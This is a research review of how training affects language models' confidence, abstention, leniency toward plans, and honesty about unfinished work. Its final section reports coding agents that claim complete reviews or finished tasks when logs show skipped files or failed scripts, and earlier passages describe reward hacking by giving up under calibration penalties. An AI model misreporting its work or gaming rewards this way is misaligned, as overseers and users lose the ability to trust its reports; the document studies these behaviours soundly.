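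For *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) wrote mathematics problems that are unsolvable because information is missing or ambiguous. Standard reinforcement learning cut the rate at which models declined to answer them by more than 80% in some cases. When the researchers made these problems 10% of the training data, the models largely regained the habit of declining, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

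This is strong evidence that training incentives cause the guessing. The models could probably already recognise many unanswerable problems, but ordinary training data contained none where declining was the right response. If the models had lost this ability, they would have had to relearn it, and so small a change in the data seems unlikely to have taught it and also produced the improvement in abstention that Shi and colleagues report on factual questions outside mathematics.

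Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found a similar effect on a wider range of questions. They tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing details and outdated information. Training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. Such training often combines imitation of worked solutions with reinforcement learning, so this result doesn't show which caused the decline.

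According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. This fits Shi and colleagues' result, although Laubrock's probes showed that information inside a model isn't always in a form the model can use.

After reinforcement learning, a model's confidence still carries some information about whether it will be right. On mathematics problems, the confidence of models trained this way is a good guide for choosing among several finished answers, if it is measured after the model has committed to a line of reasoning. Choosing answers using only this later confidence beats a majority vote by 6.1 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning gives the most useful signal for deciding when to stop reasoning early. Before reasoning starts, the most useful confidence comes from on-policy distillation,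 in which a model learns to match another model's predictions on text the first model wrote. Later in the reasoning, though, the distilled model's confidence can be higher for worse answers. All three uses depend mainly on telling good attempts from bad ones, so these results don't show which training stage makes a model too confident overall.

### Paying for accurate confidence

Developers can also keep the answer and reward the model for stating how likely it is to be right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward. If the model states confidence $c$, a right answer earns $1 - (1-c)^2$ and a wrong one $-c^2$. With a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

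$$p\bigl[1-(1-c)^2\bigr] - (1-p)c^2 = 2pc - c^2$$

The average score is highest at $c = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right, and it still gains from choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 30% chance, the average score is 0.09 if the model states 30% and −0.27 if it states 90%.

Small changes to this formula can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest one. If the reward consists of the Brier penalty alone, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right earns −0.21 on average, but a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models learn to exploit this. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B with different rewards on a question-answering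 dataset with some of the source documents removed. The table shows accuracy by difficulty, next to the average reward for an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0 under every reward listed.

| Reward | Reward for an honest 30% | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong only | 0.30 | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With Brier penalty | 0.09 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
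| With doubled Brier penalty | −0.12 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| With logarithmic penalty | −0.31 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | −0.21 | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |

The models lost accuracy only under rewards that made giving up worthwhile. With the doubled penalty, giving up earns a higher expected reward than answering when the chance of being right is below 50%. Compared with training on correctness alone, this penalty reduced the share of right answers by about 16% on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. Some models ended up answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. Tan and colleagues call this reward hacking, but a developer who wants the model to abstain below 50% might see it as the desired result. On one mathematics dataset, however, the models gave up far too often, and the doubled penalty reduced accuracy to nearly zero even on the easy problems.

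Rewards that don't encourage giving up can still encourage overconfidence or underconfidence. Under the Brier penalty, if an answer has a 50% chance of being right, stating 70% or 30% instead lowers the expected score by 0.04 points. Tan and colleagues also tested a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic rules, which lowers it by 0.055 for stating 70% but only 0.032 for stating 30%, so it favors underconfidence. A reward based only on correctness penalizes neither error. Across three small models and several datasets, the differences between rewards mostly matched these calculations. Training on correctness alone left the most overconfidence.

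On BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, Qwen 2.5 3B was overconfident after training on correctness alone and well calibrated after training with the Brier penalty. Its accuracy on easy, medium and hard problems was similar in both cases, at 95.4%, 75.5% and 32.3% without the penalty and 95.3%, 74.8% and 31.2% with it. Both versions got most of the hard problems wrong because they lacked knowledge or skill, but the reward explains why one version was too confident in its wrong answers. The right-or-wrong reward didn't necessarily create this overconfidence. It gave the model no reason to state lower confidence, so any overconfidence from earlier training could persist.

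A better confidence reward can still lower accuracy. On another mathematics dataset, DeepMath-103K, the hybrid reward lowered accuracy on easy problems from 53.1% to 33.1%, even though it doesn't reward giving up. This is possibly because it gives little reward for progress on problems the model usually fails. An answer with a 10% chance of being correct gets an average of 0.1 points under the right-or-wrong reward, 0.01 with the Brier penalty and 0.005 under the hybrid.

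### Calibration outside the training tasks

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, found that increasing the weight of a Brier penalty improved calibration but lowered accuracy. Their alternative interrupts the model at several points in its reasoning and has it answer repeatedly from each point, to estimate how often that point leads to a right answer. A small probe predicts the chance of success from the model's internal state. The model gets extra reward when the probe's average confidence is higher at the promising points than at the unpromising ones.

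A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained on mathematics and tested on other subjects too. Each table cell gives accuracy, then calibration error in percentage points.

| Test | Starting model | GRPO, right-or-wrong reward | Brier penalty | Confidence margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (five tests) | 54.3%, 10.1 | 62.1%, 13.0 | 61.0%, 18.9 | 61.8%, 9.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 32.6%, 18.2 | 38.0%, 13.0 | 36.1%, 21.8 | 38.9%, 5.1 |
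| Logic (LogiQA) | 47.8%, 33.6 | 49.0%, 15.4 | 49.5%, 40.4 | 49.7%, 14.5 |
| Science (GPQA) | 28.0%, 26.3 | 36.0%, 5.4 | 17.3%, 51.7 | 37.1%, 4.4 |

The confidence-margin reward had a lower calibration error than plain GRPO on all four rows, at about the same accuracy. Outside mathematics, the improvement over GRPO was large only for programming. Some of the difference may come from the probes, because the margin method trained its probe alongside the model, whereas Wang and colleagues had to train separate probes for the starting and GRPO models. Users don't see a probe's reading, and the experiment doesn't show that the model's own statements became better calibrated.

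Plain GRPO did less harm here than one might expect from the grading argument. It raised calibration error on mathematics, but the part due to overconfidence hardly changed on average (6.6 points before training, 6.5 after). Overconfidence grew on the two hardest sets, from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. GRPO reduced calibration error on programming, logic and science.

Evidence is mixed on whether training for stated confidence carries over to new tasks. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) used a logarithmic rule, which punishes confident errors especially hard. They report much better calibration that extended to tasks the model hadn't trained on. The Brier column in the table, which also measures stated confidence, shows the opposite, with an error of 51.7 points on science questions. Those results come from the developers of a competing method, who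 reran Damani and colleagues' method. The model's stated confidences also fell within a narrow range, which may have limited how well they could match its accuracy on unfamiliar questions.

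## Hopeful forecasts and lenient verdicts on research plans

People ask assistants whether a shop's online store will make money, or whether a planned experiment can prove its point. The answer can be too favourable even when the plan belongs to a stranger and there is nobody to flatter. Two studies tested such judgements on both base and post-trained models, and they seem to disagree about the cause. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, concluded that post-training decides whether a model leans towards optimism or pessimism. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, found that a base model judged research proposals about as leniently as its post-trained version. Much of the disagreement arises because the score in *OptimismBench* doesn't measure optimism.

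### Separate questions about success and failure

Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios about everyday life, study, work projects, business, public policy and health habits. In one, a student has attended most classes and reviewed the material, but some topics still feel unfamiliar. In one message they asked the model for the probability that the student passes the exam, and in another for the probability that the student does not pass. They repeated each question five or ten times and calculated a score that they call Skew:

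$$\text{Skew} = P(\text{success}) + P(\text{failure}) - 100$$

A consistent model scores zero, because exactly one of the two outcomes must happen. Cho and Koshiyama read a positive score as optimism and a negative one as pessimism.

Of the 16 models they tested, 14 had positive scores, from +4.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had negative scores. As a control, the researchers added 15 questions that stated or implied the right probability, such as the chance of admission to a course that accepts 25% of applicants. Every model answered these correctly and scored zero. The inconsistency therefore appears only when the models have to estimate a probability themselves.

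The score is also fairly stable. In a comparison across six languages, it varied much more between models (a standard deviation of 7.2 points) than between languages for the same model (1.5 points). Changing whether a scenario was about a stranger, the user or the user's friend shifted the score by less than 2 points, which counts against flattery as an explanation. The score evidently reflects something about each model, though not necessarily optimism.

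### Why the score does not measure hope

Swapping the two answers leaves the score unchanged. GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing, which scores −8. The reverse, a 20% chance of passing and a 72% chance of failing, would also score −8. Cho and Koshiyama call GPT-5.4's answers pessimistic, although a 72% chance means the student would probably pass. Their abstract has a similar example, in which a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Those answers score −15, so they also count as pessimistic under the paper's own rule.

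A positive score shows only that the two estimates add up to more than 100. A model could get one by being hopeful and overstating success, by being gloomy and overstating failure, or by rating whatever it is asked about as likely. The last habit resembles acquiescence bias in surveys, the tendency to agree with a question regardless of its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that turning questions into a yes-or-no format changes language models' answers across tasks and in three languages. Cho and Koshiyama write that their paired design separates optimism from acquiescence. Adding the two estimates can't do that, but subtracting one from the other can, because anything that raises both equally cancels out.

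Cho and Koshiyama report separate success and failure averages for six models, from a trial with five runs per question. The last column is success minus failure, calculated from those averages.

| Model | Average chance of success | Average chance of failure | Skew | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | −1.3 |
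| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | −5.5 |

Only Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini rated success as more likely than failure, and only slightly. GPT-5.4-mini's gap may be even smaller, because its averages elsewhere in the paper work out at 56.7% for success and 56.4% for failure. The other four models rated failure as more likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 count as optimistic by their Skew, yet they leaned towards failure more than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which counts as pessimistic. Cho and Koshiyama describe GPT-5.4-mini's result as joint inflation of both estimates rather than directional optimism. They define "classical optimism" as a success estimate above 50% and a failure estimate below 50%, which none of the six models produced.

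The difference between the two estimates still can't show that a model is *too* hopeful. The scenarios are invented, so they have no outcomes to check the estimates against, and nobody knows how often students like the one in the scenario pass. A model that rates success at 54% could be too hopeful, too pessimistic or right. Khaitan and colleagues could call GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts too high because they could compare them with its results on the 100 conjectures.

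The same weakness affects a test in which Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and told it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0, which they say removes only about a third of its bias. But if it had followed this instruction by taking five points off every chance of success and adding five to every chance of failure, its Skew would have stayed the same and the warning would have seemed useless.

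In a smaller trial with seven models and ten scenarios, the researchers asked each model how strongly it would recommend acting and, separately, how strongly it would recommend not acting. For six of the seven models, the two ratings added up to less than 100, which Cho and Koshiyama interpret as caution. Llama 3.3 70B's ratings added up to only about 30. A cautious model would strongly recommend not acting, but Llama recommended neither option strongly. Its low total also suggests that the high probability scores don't come from a general habit of choosing large numbers, since Llama's probability estimates added up to 113.

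### What post-training did to the estimates

Cho and Koshiyama tested whether post-training causes the bias by putting the same questions to the base and post-trained versions of eleven models. Some base models often failed to give a usable answer, and their scores cover only their usable answers.

| Model | Usable answers from base model | Base Skew | Post-trained Skew | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
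| Qwen2.5 7B | at least 91% | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | at least 91% | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | at least 91% | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | at least 91% | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | at least 91% | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | at least 91% | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | at least 91% | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58–63% | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
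| Llama 3.1 70B | 58–63% | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | at least 91% | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11% | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

After post-training, the score fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. Missing answers probably don't explain the Llama result, because the two Llama 3.2 pairs changed the most and their base models nearly always gave usable answers. We can learn little from the Mistral pair. If post-training were equally likely to raise or lower the score, all five Qwen pairs would fall by chance one time in 32, and all four Llama pairs would rise one time in 16. Those probabilities double if a uniform change in either direction would have counted as a finding. Models in the same family also share much of their training, so the pairs are not really independent trials.

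Post-training is still a sensible explanation for the pattern because the two versions of each model share their earlier training. The change is in the sum of the estimates for success and failure. Gemma 2 2B's total rose from 82.5% to 136%, so its post-trained version gave the outcomes it was asked about an average probability of 68%, even though exactly half of them must happen. This looks more like agreement with the question than optimism. Cho and Koshiyama don't give separate success and failure averages for these pairs, so post-training may have raised the Llama models' estimates of success, of failure or of both.

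A higher score can even mean a more consistent model. Llama 3.2 1B's total rose from 66 to 107, which is much closer to 100.

Cho and Koshiyama suggest that the families differ because Llama 3's training rewarded helpfulness while Qwen's gave more weight to truthfulness. They present this as a hypothesis and didn't audit or change any reward. For Gemma, which moved the most, they suggest imitation as the cause, because its training included learning to match a larger conversational model.

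Some of the inconsistency may come from limited ability. Cho and Koshiyama gave five models a series of questions with progressively stronger evidence for or against an outcome. In English, the models moved their estimate the wrong way in 28–33% of comparisons. Random variation between answers could cause some of these reversals when two pieces of evidence are nearly equal in strength. The same models rarely made the simpler mistake of rating two events together as more likely than one of them alone (0–10%). They can apparently apply the basic rules of probability but have trouble keeping their estimates consistent.

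### Judging a research plan before the results are in

Research proposals come closer to having known correct answers, because experts have already judged them. Ho and colleagues started with 35,209 papers submitted between 2022 and 2026 to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference with public reviews. ICLR's reviewers score each paper's soundness separately from its overall merit. The researchers kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and agreed with each other. They labelled a paper sound if its average soundness score was at least 3 and unsound if it was at most 2, and dropped the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro then turned each paper into a proposal by extracting its hypothesis and planned experiments but not its results. Other models checked the extracted claims against the paper, and the researchers kept a proposal if the paper supported at least 70% of them.

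This left 641 sound proposals and 458 unsound ones. One unsound proposal includes the claim that using the absolute value function inside a neural network makes the network suitable for generating images, but the only planned test uses MNIST, a very easy set of handwritten digits. Its reviewers gave it the lowest possible soundness score.

Twelve models had to classify each proposal as "low" or "high" and justify the choice. On average, they approved 74.0% of the unsound proposals and 91.8% of the sound ones. Llama 3.3 70B approved 98.0% of the unsound proposals. GPT-5.4 was the strictest, approving 35.4% of the unsound proposals and 74.6% of the sound ones. The models did no better on proposals from 2026, which were less likely to be in their training data.

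The labels come from reviewers who had read the whole paper, so disappointing results may have lowered their opinion of a reasonable plan. To check this, Ho and colleagues recruited 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the same text the models saw, with one researcher per proposal. Of these 327, the models approved 64.8% of the proposals the researchers judged unsound and 65.3% of those the conference labels marked unsound. The reviewers' knowledge of the results therefore doesn't explain the high rate of false approvals.

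Expert scores for research proposals are themselves noisy. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts' scores for 50 proposals had a correlation of only 0.56. The three best AI judges' scores correlated about as well with the experts' average (0.51 to 0.59), and *IdeaScientist* concludes that such judges are a reasonable substitute for experts. But correlation can't detect leniency, because adding 20 points to every score a judge gives would leave the correlation unchanged.

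### A stricter prompt moves the threshold

Ho and colleagues tried a second prompt, which told the models to answer "low" unless the evidence for a rigorous plan was clear. The average rate of false approvals fell from 74.0% to 19.9%. But the share of sound proposals that the models recognised also fell, from 91.8% to 36.2%, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal it was given.

The formulas for sensitivity ($d'$) and criterion ($c$) show how much of this is a change in standards. Under the standard prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 approved 97.2% of sound proposals and 71.8% of unsound ones:

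$$d' = z(0.972) - z(0.718) = 1.91 - 0.58 = 1.33$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(1.91 + 0.58) = -1.24$$

Under the stricter prompt it approved 66.4% and 27.8%:

$$d' = z(0.664) - z(0.278) = 0.42 + 0.59 = 1.01$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(0.42 - 0.59) = +0.08$$

The stricter prompt moved Opus 4.6 from very lenient to almost neutral but did not improve its ability to tell sound proposals from unsound ones. If only its approval threshold had changed, the model would have approved about 72% of the sound proposals and 23% of the unsound ones, slightly better than its actual results. This apparent loss of sensitivity may be partly an artefact, because the formulas assume equal spread, which often doesn't hold for language models.

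The same calculation for other models leads to different conclusions than the false-approval rates alone. The table lists the share of sound proposals each model approved, then the share of unsound ones.

| Model | Approved, standard prompt | $d'$ | $c$ | Approved, stricter prompt | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97%, 72% | 1.33 | −1.24 | 66%, 28% | 1.01 | +0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95%, 63% | 1.30 | −0.98 | 19%, 6% | 0.70 | +1.24 |
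| Gemini 3 Flash | 98%, 80% | 1.22 | −1.46 | 60%, 24% | 0.98 | +0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75%, 35% | 1.04 | −0.14 | 0%, 0% | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99%, 98% | 0.46 | −2.28 | 76%, 61% | 0.44 | −0.49 |
| Kimi-Linear 48B | 85%, 86% | −0.07 | −1.05 | 47%, 50% | −0.07 | +0.04 |

Under the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 approved half as many unsound proposals as Opus 4.6 because it had a higher threshold for approval, even though it was worse at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. Kimi-Linear, a smaller model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, couldn't tell them apart at all, and the stricter prompt made it reject more of both.

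Leniency accounts for a large part of Opus 4.6's false approvals. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, the model would approve about 25% of the unsound proposals instead of 72%. It would also reject about 25% of the sound ones, and no threshold could eliminate both kinds of error.

Human experts did better on the same text. The percentages that Ho and colleagues report for the 327 proposals imply that the experts judged 86 sound, 119 had a conference label of sound, and 69 were in both groups. Measured against the conference labels, the experts approved 58% of the sound proposals and 8% of the unsound ones, a sensitivity of 1.60 with a criterion of +0.60. With the stricter prompt, Opus 4.6 had almost the same criterion on these proposals (+0.55) but approved 41% of the sound ones and 19% of the unsound ones, a sensitivity of 0.67. It was therefore about as strict as the experts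 but considerably worse at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. The comparison is rough and doesn't establish the best that people can do, because only one expert, chosen for knowledge of the field, judged each proposal.

Looking up earlier research didn't clearly help either. Ho and colleagues tested ScholarEval, a system that retrieves related papers before scoring a plan. They call it modestly better than direct prompting on a measure that combines both kinds of error. At its best threshold, it approved 73.3% of sound proposals and 65.7% of unsound ones, a sensitivity of only 0.2. Direct prompting had a sensitivity of 0.6 to 0.7 on the same proposals with either prompt. ScholarEval scored better on the combined measure because its threshold was less extreme. The comparison included only 108 unsound proposals.

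### Noticing a flaw without acting on it

The models do respond to the content of a plan. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and metrics in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate dropped from 77% to 1%, so it can evidently detect a glaring mismatch.

When the flaws were subtler, the models sometimes identified the problem but approved the plan anyway. One proposal promised an efficient speech-processing model, but its reviewers had complained about unfair comparisons and missing analyses. GPT-5.4 pointed out that the plan included no measure of speed or memory, but still rated it "high". Ho and colleagues suggest that models may interpret "high" to mean only that a plan has no fundamental flaw. If so, some of the leniency comes from how the models interpreted the question.

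Asking a model to choose between two plans largely removes the need to decide how good a plan must be to pass. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiments from published machine-learning papers and had a model add one flaw to a copy of each, typically changing about 2% of the text. Models were then asked to pick the sounder version. The test used 1,858 pairs, after removing ones that were easy for several models. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the original with the two versions shown in either order, so guessing would score 25%. Opus 4.6 scored 43%, and the newer Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Human reviewers judged about 86% of the pairs valid, so some of the remaining errors may be due to invalid pairs.

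Opus 4.6 therefore often failed even when no approval threshold was involved, which suggests a real weakness in judgement. Part of that weakness is that it doesn't reliably act on flaws it can identify. It often chose correctly when the plans were in one order but not the other, and in 92% of those cases its explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw. When models chose the flawed version, they sometimes treated extra detail or common practice as a sign of rigour. Telling Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that one of the plans contained a flaw made them choose correctly more often. This effect differs from that of the stricter prompt in *SoundnessBench*. Lower standards can't explain a wrong choice between two plans, so the hint must have helped the models find the flaw or give it more weight.

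Judging one plan at a time was harder. Ebadian and colleagues had models score each plan from 0 to 100 without seeing the other version. Opus 5 gave the original the higher score 68.8% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. When people ask an assistant about their own plan, it usually has to judge the plan this way too, because there is no flawed copy to compare it with.

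### Whether post-training made the verdicts lenient

Ho and colleagues compared base and post-trained verdicts for one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Under the standard prompt, the base version approved 92.5% of the sound proposals and 81.0% of the unsound ones, while the post-trained version approved 92.8% and 80.8%. Both versions had a sensitivity of just under 0.6 and a criterion of about −1.2, so post-training made no visible difference to either measure.

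The two versions did differ under the stricter prompt. The base model approved 3.4% of the sound proposals and 1.3% of the unsound ones, while the post-trained version approved 17.2% and 10.7%. Ho and colleagues describe this as modest robustness to pressure from the prompt. The post-trained version was also more lenient under this prompt, though both rejected far too many sound proposals.

Ho and colleagues suggest that the leniency may start before post-training. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) offers one possible reason. More than 85% of published results are positive, so a model trained on the literature may be poor at recognizing failure when it reviews research. The paper describes this as an untested hypothesis. If it is correct, the leniency would come from the training text, with no reward involved.

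A single pair of models is weak evidence, and this base model may not be a clean baseline. Qwen, the team that made it, says the base version had only pretraining, but that this included the markers that open and close chat turns. The model may therefore have picked up some leniency from other assistants' conversations. A Llama pair might also have given a different result, because in Cho and Koshiyama's comparison, post-training lowered the estimates of every Qwen model and raised those of every Llama model.

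The two studies are compatible. One shows that post-training can raise or lower a model's probability estimates, depending on the model family, and the other shows that one base model was already lenient towards weak proposals. Neither study changed a reward and retrained a model, so they provide no direct evidence that rewards made models hopeful about plans, but they don't rule it out for models outside the one pair. The easiest next step would be to run *SoundnessBench* on the Llama pairs, where post-training had the larger effect on probabilities. If the post-trained versions approved more of both sound and unsound proposals than their base models did, but could tell the two apart about as well, post-training would become a much more likely cause of the leniency in that family.

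## Agents that report unfinished work as finished

It is easier to check whether a coding agent opened a file than to judge whether a research plan is sound, which even experts can dispute. The software around the agent logs every command it runs and the resulting output, so a final report that conflicts with the log is false, even if the rest of the work is good.

Ryan Greenblatt, writing as a heavy user in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), reported that Claude Opus 4.5 fairly consistently left parts of large, loosely specified tasks undone and then said it had finished. It mostly skipped the trickier parts, where nobody could see at a glance whether the work was complete. Its final messages often listed everything it had done, sometimes with check marks, and left out or played down what it hadn't. Opus 4.6 did this less, though Greenblatt credits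 most of the improvement to its larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

One task was to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits, and to let the program be interrupted at certain points. Opus 4.5 wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones, and it added no points where the program could be interrupted. The existing tests passed because the code they covered hadn't changed. In its final message, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept backward compatibility. In another case, an agent ran a script to set up some new machines. The script failed and printed errors, but the agent reported that the task was done.

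Greenblatt calls this pattern apparent-success-seeking. On many kinds of task, the model acts to appear successful, sometimes in ways that make the actual work worse. He suspects this comes from a collection of habits that scored well in training rather than one coherent goal. He mainly blames reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to check, where a grader may reward an agent for silently skipping a part it would visibly fail. He also considers that training may have taught Opus 4.5 to finish early to avoid a length penalty or a truncated run, since it often stopped just before it ran out of context. That would explain why it stops early, but not why it doesn't mention the missing parts.

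He acknowledges that this is speculative. His tasks are unusually difficult and hard to check, and he often runs agents for long periods without supervision, so typical users probably see less of the problem. His experience is mostly with Anthropic's models, and other people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells its work less. He also hadn't seen Anthropic's models lie directly and with obvious intent.

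Greenblatt's most useful observation is that a model asked "did you complete the full instructions?" typically admits at once that it didn't. This is evidence that the model knew the work was unfinished, although a pointed question can also suggest its own answer. When Greenblatt asked for a review of possible issues, the model sometimes took this as a hint that there was one, and once it kept asking him what he was hinting at when nothing was wrong. The admission is good evidence of knowledge only if the model doesn't also make it when the work is complete, and anecdotes can't establish that.

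### Checking the report against the log

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* introduces OverclaimBench (September 2026), a set of five tasks that measure how often agents overclaim. An agent overclaims if it reports work in its final response that its log shows it didn't do. This definition doesn't require guessing the agent's intentions or judging the quality of its work.

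In each task, the agent reviews a collection of files and writes a short report. It might audit the security of a billing service (100 files), check a cloud infrastructure configuration (100), decide whether a payments service is ready for release (221), vet mathematical proofs (240), or plan two weeks of work from a software team's backlog (519). The prompt also asks the agent to describe how it scoped its review. The eight commercial models in the test had room to read every file, since the largest collection fills 76% of the smallest context window among them and the others fill 27% or less.

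The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent saw at least one line that appears in no other file. This rule is generous, because an agent that read one such line of a long file got credit for the whole file. If an agent left any file unopened, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the agent's report with the lists of opened and unopened files, then classified the report as admitting the gap, not mentioning it, or falsely claiming a complete review. The researchers call the last two misleading. They repeated these judgements eight times per run, and all eight agreed in 91% of cases.

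Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the model left at least one file unopened. It claimed a full review in 52.8% of these incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%. The first two groups, 80.4% of incomplete runs, were misleading. The last three columns of the table are percentages of each model's incomplete runs.

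| Model | Runs with unopened files | Admitted the gap | Silent | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
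| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 18% | 9% | 74% |

Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material falsely claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. So although a single missed file was enough to make a run incomplete, most of the false claims were not near misses. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 payment files and wrote that it had read all 221, "not a sample".

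The silent reports can be accurate in every detail. GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the agent.

Agents can also report a gap properly. In one proof review, Opus 5 said it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named 113 unread ones as the main gap.

These percentages don't represent agent work in general. The researchers developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models, and they chose large, spread-out collections partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Yang and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of reports, which is probably a better guide to ordinary use, though they counted claims of every kind, not only those about coverage.

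### More reading did not bring more candour

Some of the agents handed part of the reading to subagents, which are copies of a model that work on a piece of the task and report back. To test the effect of this, the researchers ran 1,200 more reviews with three Claude and three GPT-5.6 models. The prompt required subagents in half of the runs and forbade them in the other half.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
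|---|---|---|
| Runs that opened every file | 43.0% | 67.5% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Using subagents left fewer reviews incomplete, which made misleading reports less common overall. But when a review was still incomplete, the agent was even less likely to say so. This change came from the Claude models, since the GPT-5.6 models were already misleading in nearly all their incomplete runs. One possible reason for the change is that the main agent relies on its subagents' reports and doesn't know what they left unread. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without checking them. The runs that remained incomplete may also have differed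 from those that became complete, so the two percentages may not describe comparable runs.

Comparing the two experiments suggests that the prompt also matters. Opus 5 never used subagents in the main evaluation, and it left files unopened in 61 of 100 runs. In the second experiment, where subagents were forbidden, the prompt told it to "carry out and synthesize all of the work yourself", and it left files unopened in only 28 of 100. The researchers didn't plan this comparison, and the other five models changed less, but a plain instruction to do all the work may have prevented many incomplete reviews by Opus 5. Of its remaining incomplete reviews, 75% were misleading, compared with 59% in the main evaluation, so the instruction didn't make the model more candid.

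Within the Claude and GPT-5.6 families, more capable models were about as likely as less capable ones to mislead when they left a review incomplete. If limited ability caused the false reports, stronger models should have made fewer of them. But each family had only three models, all recent, and a much weaker model might behave differently.

### What the false claims hid

Each collection contained between one and four planted defects, such as a disabled fraud alarm or a payment record that stored full card numbers. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that didn't mention their unopened files missed 42.0%, and agents that admitted to them missed 76.8%. Admitting that a review was incomplete evidently didn't help agents find defects, but a user who knows this can ask for the remaining files to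 be reviewed.

The agent missed defects mostly because it had not read all the lines needed to identify them. When all those lines were in its context, it reported the defect 83.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% otherwise.

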